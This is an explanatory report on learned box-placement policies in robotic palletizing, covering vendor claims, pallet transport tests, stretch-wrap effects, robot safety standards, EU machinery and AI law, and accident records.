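Ambi Robotics, a Californian company, gives the clearest account of learned placement in a commercial product. Its AmbiStack robot, which entered limited production in 2025, stacks boxes without knowing their sizes in advance. The company trains the placement policy by reinforcement learning in simulation. According to co-founder Jeff Mahler, the policy receives a reward only if the stack stays up until the end, and the reward is larger for denser stacks. The reward calculation uses models of stability, friction and crushing. The company does not mention a separate program that can refuse a placement.

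In a later statement, Ambi Robotics (2026) reports that AmbiStack works in logistics hubs across the United States and has raised customers' throughput fivefold. The statement includes no figures for fallen stacks, crushed boxes or calls for human help.

Jacobi Robotics sells OmniPalletizer, planning software that other companies build into robot cells. Its website comes closer to describing a veto. The company writes that the software "enforces" crush limits and heavy-to-light stacking, and its page *One AI Platform for All Mixed-Case Palletizing* adds that a simulator runs every move before the robot makes it. But that page also describes the rules as honored "by default", which leaves open whether someone can override them. The company calls its planner AI but doesn't explain whether a trained network ranks the positions. Its page *What Makes Store-Ready Pallets Hard?* describes a fallback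 in which a small buffer holds boxes that arrive too early, as a person would set eggs aside until the heavy goods are on the pallet.

One of these cells has run at a defense manufacturer since late 2025, handling thousands of boxes a day. Jacobi Robotics' *Mixed Case Deployment with Delta Tech* (2026) claims "100% stability on all pallets" there, but it does not define stability or give the number of pallets, so the claim can't be used to set an upper limit on the failure rate.

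Dexterity publishes more numbers, but they concern loading trailers. A company press release on RoboticsTomorrow, *Dexterity's World Model, Foresight, Delivers a Big Leap for Physical AI*, lists palletizing among the other uses of its software. The company's model, Foresight, predicts how boxes will move. Chavez's *Introducing Foresight* describes how planners use it to simulate candidate placements and reject those from which the robot couldn't recover. This veto relies on a prediction, so its reliability depends on the model.

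*Inside Foresight* (Chavez, 2026) reports results for four sets of box data, each with 800 simulated walls of boxes. In each set, between 99.7 and 100 percent of the walls stood. Even if all 800 walls in a set stood, the true failure rate could be almost one wall in 200. When the simulator shifted the observed positions of boxes by up to 3 centimeters, the average tilt of a box rose from 2.3 to 3.7 degrees.

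The production figures cover 5,000 boxes. For 3,273 of them, the program planned a placement before the previous move had finished, using a prediction of where the boxes would be. In 45 cases the prediction was wrong and the plan failed a check against the latest sensor data. The program found a new plan for 36 of these boxes, and the robot returned the other nine to the pick-up point for another attempt. Chavez puts the mismatches at 0.63 percent, but 45 out of 3,273 is 1.4 percent. The check stopped all 45 plans in time, but Chavez doesn't report how many boxes fell after the robot released them.

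Dexterity's data also show a weakness in tests that present boxes in random order. Chavez compared real sequences totaling more than 500,000 boxes to shuffled copies. In groups of 25 consecutive boxes, the number of heavy ones varied about 1.4 times as much in the real data, because warehouses release similar goods together. A load check therefore has to handle long runs of heavy boxes that a shuffled test would rarely produce.

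Other manufacturers make broader claims. Progressive Robotics says it trained its stacking algorithm on millions of sequences (Automated Warehouse, *Progressive Robotics announces mixed-case palletizing on the fly*). FlexLink's AI calculates a stable position for each box, according to Automated Warehouse's *FlexLink introduces AI-driven mixed palletizer*. With Robotiq's recipes, in contrast, a person decides the pattern.

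All these figures come from the companies themselves. In these accounts, Ambi Robotics, Jacobi Robotics and Dexterity give no rates for collapsed stacks, damaged goods or human interventions, and there seems to be no independent count. Companies can collect such figures. For example, Fortune (2026) reports a claim by Nomagic, which makes robots that pick goods for orders, that a new AI model roughly halved the rate at which its robots got stuck and needed help, though this is also the company's own figure and concerns picking rather than palletizing.

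### Transport tests for the finished load

After the robot has finished, the complete wrapped pallet, which packaging engineers call a unit load, has to withstand forklift handling and usually transport by truck. Under the *Inspection Procedures* chapter of Directive 2014/47/EU, European roadside inspectors may check that loads can move only minimally relative to each other, even in an emergency.

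*Informative Guidance* (2025), from the European Safe Logistics Association (EUMOS), lists the accelerations that cargo on a road vehicle must withstand: 0.8 g forward during braking and 0.5 g backward and to either side, where 1 g is the acceleration of gravity. For rail, it assumes 1 g along the direction of travel. These values are far above the 0.1 g in the earlier braking-margin example.

By the same formula, braking at 0.8 g has the same tipping effect on that 1.4-meter column as moving its center of mass 56 centimeters forward. A free-standing column of 40-centimeter boxes tips once its center of mass shifts more than 20 centimeters, so it would fall however well each box was supported. A load that fills a pallet 120 centimeters long and moves as one block can tolerate a shift of 60 centimeters, which is just enough. The boxes therefore have to move as one block to survive a truck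 journey, and support rules don't ensure that.

Boxes can also slide when the vehicle brakes. If the friction coefficient between two layers is 0.3, friction can slow the upper layer at no more than 0.3 g. When the vehicle brakes at 0.8 g, the upper layer accelerates forward at 0.5 g relative to the layer below and slides 22 centimeters in 0.3 seconds. A static check can't reveal this problem because nothing pushes the layer sideways when the load is at rest.

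The EUMOS 40509 test measures such movements. A machine accelerates the unit load horizontally, and POLIFILM's *Test Procedure and Test Equipment*, by a maker of packaging film, describes levels of up to 0.8 g that last at least 300 milliseconds. The limits below are those that Matyja (2024), in *Determining the optimal number of stretch film layers*, used in a simulation study:

| Movement | Limit | For a load 1.5 meters tall |
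|---|---|---|
| Temporary, during the test | 10% of the load's height | 150 mm |
| Permanent, after the test | 5% of the load's height | 75 mm |
| Between layers | 2% of the load's height | 30 mm |

A separate limit of 40 millimeters applies to permanent movement near the bottom. Matyja applies a fixed limit of 60 millimeters to permanent movement in loads up to 1.2 meters tall, while POLIFILM's *EUMOS 40509* applies it to taller ones. The limit for a 1.8-meter load is therefore 90 millimeters in Matyja's account and 60 in POLIFILM's, so a tester needs to consult the standard itself.

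A tilt test needs less equipment than an acceleration test. A forklift raises one end of a plate with the pallet on it. At 38.7 degrees, the angle whose tangent is 0.8, gravity reproduces the ratio of sideways to downward force at 0.8 g. Matyja (2020), in *Tilt test of a pallet load unit*, simulated both tests and found that the layers moved quite differently, but both tests led to a similar estimate of how much film the load needed. Matyja recommends the tilt test as a cheap trial before the acceleration test.

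In ISO's *Packaging* (ISO 10531, published in 1992 and confirmed in 2024), testers raise one end of the load 20 centimeters and let it drop, then subject the load to horizontal impacts, vibration and compression. A stack that survives steady braking can still fail under vibration, because the boxes press less firmly on one another as the truck bed drops. This reduces the friction holding them in place, and repeated small slips can add up.

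In the United States, ISTA, which sets standards for packaging tests, has a pass-or-fail test for horizontal impacts during mechanical handling. ASTM International's *Standard Test Method for Evaluation of Mechanical Handling of Unitized Loads* (ASTM D5331) has a narrower purpose, mainly comparing wrapping films, so a good result on it doesn't certify a stacking policy.

How rigid a pallet has to be also depends on the vehicle. EUMOS lets engineers count support from trailer walls and neighboring pallets. The front wall of a trailer certified under EN 12642-XL can take 50 percent of the payload, but EUMOS assumes no support from the front wall of an uncertified trailer. The pallets should stand in compact rows, with no gap at the front and less than 15 centimeters of total gap toward the rear doors or walls. A stack that ends short of the pallet's edge also leaves a gap, which EUMOS calls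 underhang. A mask that forbids boxes beyond the edge doesn't prevent underhang, but a policy could learn to avoid it.

Mixed-case pallets are hard to test this way because the robot builds each one differently and never repeats a pattern that passed. A factory that ships thousands of identical pallets can test a few and keep using the same pattern. A warehouse could test a sample of mixed pallets, preferably one with the tallest and least regular stacks, but the result would be a failure rate for the process and would not certify the next pallet.

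### What stretch wrap changes

Stretch film is the usual way to make the boxes act as one object. According to Virginia Tech, 65 percent of unit loads are wrapped in it. The film squeezes the load and pulls harder as shifting boxes stretch it further. This provides the sideways force that an equilibrium solver with friction may wrongly include in its calculation for an unwrapped stack.

In the tilt study, Matyja simulated nine identical 50-kilogram layers stacked 1.35 meters high. The coefficient of friction between moving layers was 0.3. Without film, the stack became unstable at a fairly small angle. Four wraps kept the layers together for a while, but the stack still failed. With ten wraps, the layers moved about 8 centimeters in the acceleration test and came to rest 2 centimeters from where they started, well inside the limits for a load of that height. Additional wraps improved stability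 further, but each helped less than the one before.

The later study covered 108 combinations of weight, height, friction and number of layers, and Matyja fitted a formula to the results. For a load 1 meter tall with a friction coefficient of 0.25, the formula gives about 7 wraps at 200 kilograms, 20 at 600 and 34 at 1,000. Taller loads of the same weight needed fewer wraps, probably because each wrap in the model covers the load's whole height and so applies more film per kilogram. In a trial on 100 random loads, the formula was off by at most four wraps.

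These figures shouldn't be used directly in the software of a mixed-case cell. The model treats each layer as one rigid block that can slide but not tip, whereas a mixed pallet may not have layers. Film also touches only the boxes that stick out, so a box 5 centimeters behind its neighbors can still slide until it meets the film. Flush sides would make the wrap more effective, which is a reason to include them in the policy's reward.

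The stack also has to reach the wrapping machine without film, and some of these machines spin the pallet on a turntable. At 12 turns a minute, a box at the corner of a 120 by 80 centimeter pallet accelerates at about 0.12 g. For a free-standing column 1.4 meters tall, this has the same tipping effect as moving its center of mass 8 centimeters outward. A placement check could include a margin of 8 centimeters, but not one of 56 centimeters.

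### How a cell protects people

A safety function is a machine function that reduces a risk to people, such as stopping the arm when someone steps through a light curtain, a row of light beams across an opening. The standard ISO 13849-1 defines five performance levels (PLs) for how reliably a control system carries out a safety function, from *a* (lowest) to *e* (highest).

ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, received its first major revision since 2011 in 2025. According to Automation World's *A3 Updates Industrial Robot Safety Standards*, the new edition states requirements for safety functions that the old one only implied. IBF Solutions, a consultancy for machine safety, lists default levels for several functions:

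| Safety function | What it does | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Ends all hazardous movement when a person presses the button | PL c |
| Protective stop | Stops hazardous movement when a safeguard, such as a scanner, triggers | PL d |
| Reduced speed | Keeps the robot at or below a set speed, at most 250 mm per second | PL d |

A cell can keep people away with a fence, or detect them with light curtains and scanners. Servo Dynamics' *Safer, Clearer, and More Explicit* notes that integrators can also use the robot's safety functions to let people and the robot share a space. In these collaborative cells, limits on speed and contact force reduce the harm if the arm touches someone. The 2025 edition includes the guidance for such cells, which was previously published separately as ISO/TS 15066.

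Commercial palletizers protect people by the same means. AmbiStack has light curtains and floor lasers, and it keeps the robot away from a full pallet while an operator removes it. Safety scanners come standard with one of Robotiq's cells, according to Automated Warehouse's *Robotiq introduces two products for smarter palletizing*. In Jacobi's projects, the integrator keeps control of the cell's hardware and industrial controllers, so the company responsible for protecting people may not be the one that wrote the placement software.

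All these functions act on the robot, so even an emergency stop can't stop a carton that is already falling. A carton that falls 1.5 meters lands at 5.4 meters per second, more than 20 times the arm's reduced speed. A fence protects people from both the arm and falling cartons if it stands far enough away. A 1.5-meter column that topples in one piece reaches about 1.5 meters from its base, and loose boxes can roll farther. The operator who fetches the finished pallet comes within that distance, often before the pallet is wrapped. A conveyor that carries the pallet to a wrapper inside the fence would remove most of this exposure.

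### Could a placement check be a safety function?

An engineer might want to claim the check as a safety function that stops the robot from ever releasing a box that could fall on someone. The robot can usually keep hold of the box, so the check has one property that a safety function needs, a safe response. However, the equipment and the inputs make the claim difficult.

According to KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, the new edition generally requires robots to meet PL d with Category 3, or one of two equivalents. Under Category 3, no single fault may disable the safety function. An ordinary camera connected to one computer doesn't meet this condition, because if the camera freezes and keeps sending an old image, the program may approve placing a box in a space that is no longer free. Adding a second camera and computer and comparing the results could expose many such faults,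 but both computers would still accept the same wrong weight from the product database.

One of KEBA's alternatives is a dangerous failure rate below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about one failure in 258 years of continuous operation. A robot would have to run for about 770 years without a dangerous failure to demonstrate that rate by trial alone at 95 percent confidence. The largest warehouse trial, with 6,891 boxes at 10 seconds each, amounts to 19 hours. The comparison is a little unfair because engineers calculate such rates from data on hardware faults and limit software errors through strict development rules, but it shows that a clean trial record can't replace that work.

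A manufacturer could overcome the electronic problems, at some expense, by running a simple support rule on a safety controller with two independent height sensors approved for the purpose. A fixed rule has a clear advantage over a learned mask because an assessor can compare its code with a written specification. But the assessment would cover only the rule. The controller and sensors would not detect that a carton had softened in damp air, so the box could fall even if every component worked.

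People are therefore better protected if the design assumes that any stack may fall. The placement check then protects the goods and makes falls rarer, while the fence and scanners perform the safety functions. Dexterity's *Full-Stack Physical AI* uses the phrase "safety-rated Physical AI", but before relying on it, a buyer would need to know which function is rated and at what performance level.

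### European law on learned components

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, which replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027, makes a similar distinction. Manufacturers must involve an outside assessment body when a system with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning performs a safety function. This requirement doesn't apply to a learned policy that only chooses positions for boxes while conventional devices protect people, but it may well apply if the manufacturer presents a learned mask as protection for people. It is unclear whether the requirement covers a network with fixed weights, since the network no longer evolves after training.

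The regulation also prohibits the control system of any autonomous machine from making it act outside its defined task and space. For a palletizing robot, limits on the arm's movement can satisfy much of this requirement without any assessment of the stack.

The EU's AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a product or a safety component of one, and the product law requires an outside assessment. An ordinary placement policy would normally fall outside this class for the same reason as above. The act, as adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2027 as the date for these obligations. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as August 2028, and legislators then also debated how far the act should apply directly to machinery. Manufacturers would need to check the amended text before planning around either date.

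### What accident records can show

Official accident records mostly describe people caught by machines. Larry Layne of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health searched American records of workplace deaths from 1992 to 2017 and found 41 that involved robots. In most cases a stationary robot struck the victim, often during maintenance. Conventional palletizers push whole layers of identical boxes onto a pallet, and OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, has investigated cases of workers crushed inside them while clearing jams or making repairs.

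A technician died in South Korea in November 2023 in an accident with a robot that lifted boxes of peppers onto pallets. News agencies reported that the robot grabbed him while he was checking its sensor and crushed him against a conveyor. A reliable way to cut the arm's power before anyone came within reach could have prevented his death.

Falling loads also injure people, but the records contain little information about whether a person, a fixed pattern or a trained policy stacked them. The records also leave out most collapses, because American employers must report only deaths, hospital admissions, amputations and lost eyes to OSHA. A stack that falls inside a fence and breaks only the goods never appears. Even a complete list of injuries would not give an injury rate without the number of pallets that each kind of system has built.

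A lack of accident reports about learned placement is weak evidence that it is safe. To trace a fallen box to a decision, an investigator would need the height map, the box weights in the database, the mask, the position the policy chose and a scan taken after release. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to provide for recording the decisions of software that performs a safety function, and to keep the data for a year. A placement policy for a robot behind a fence performs no safety function, so whether the data exist after an accident depends largely on the manufacturer and the warehouse.
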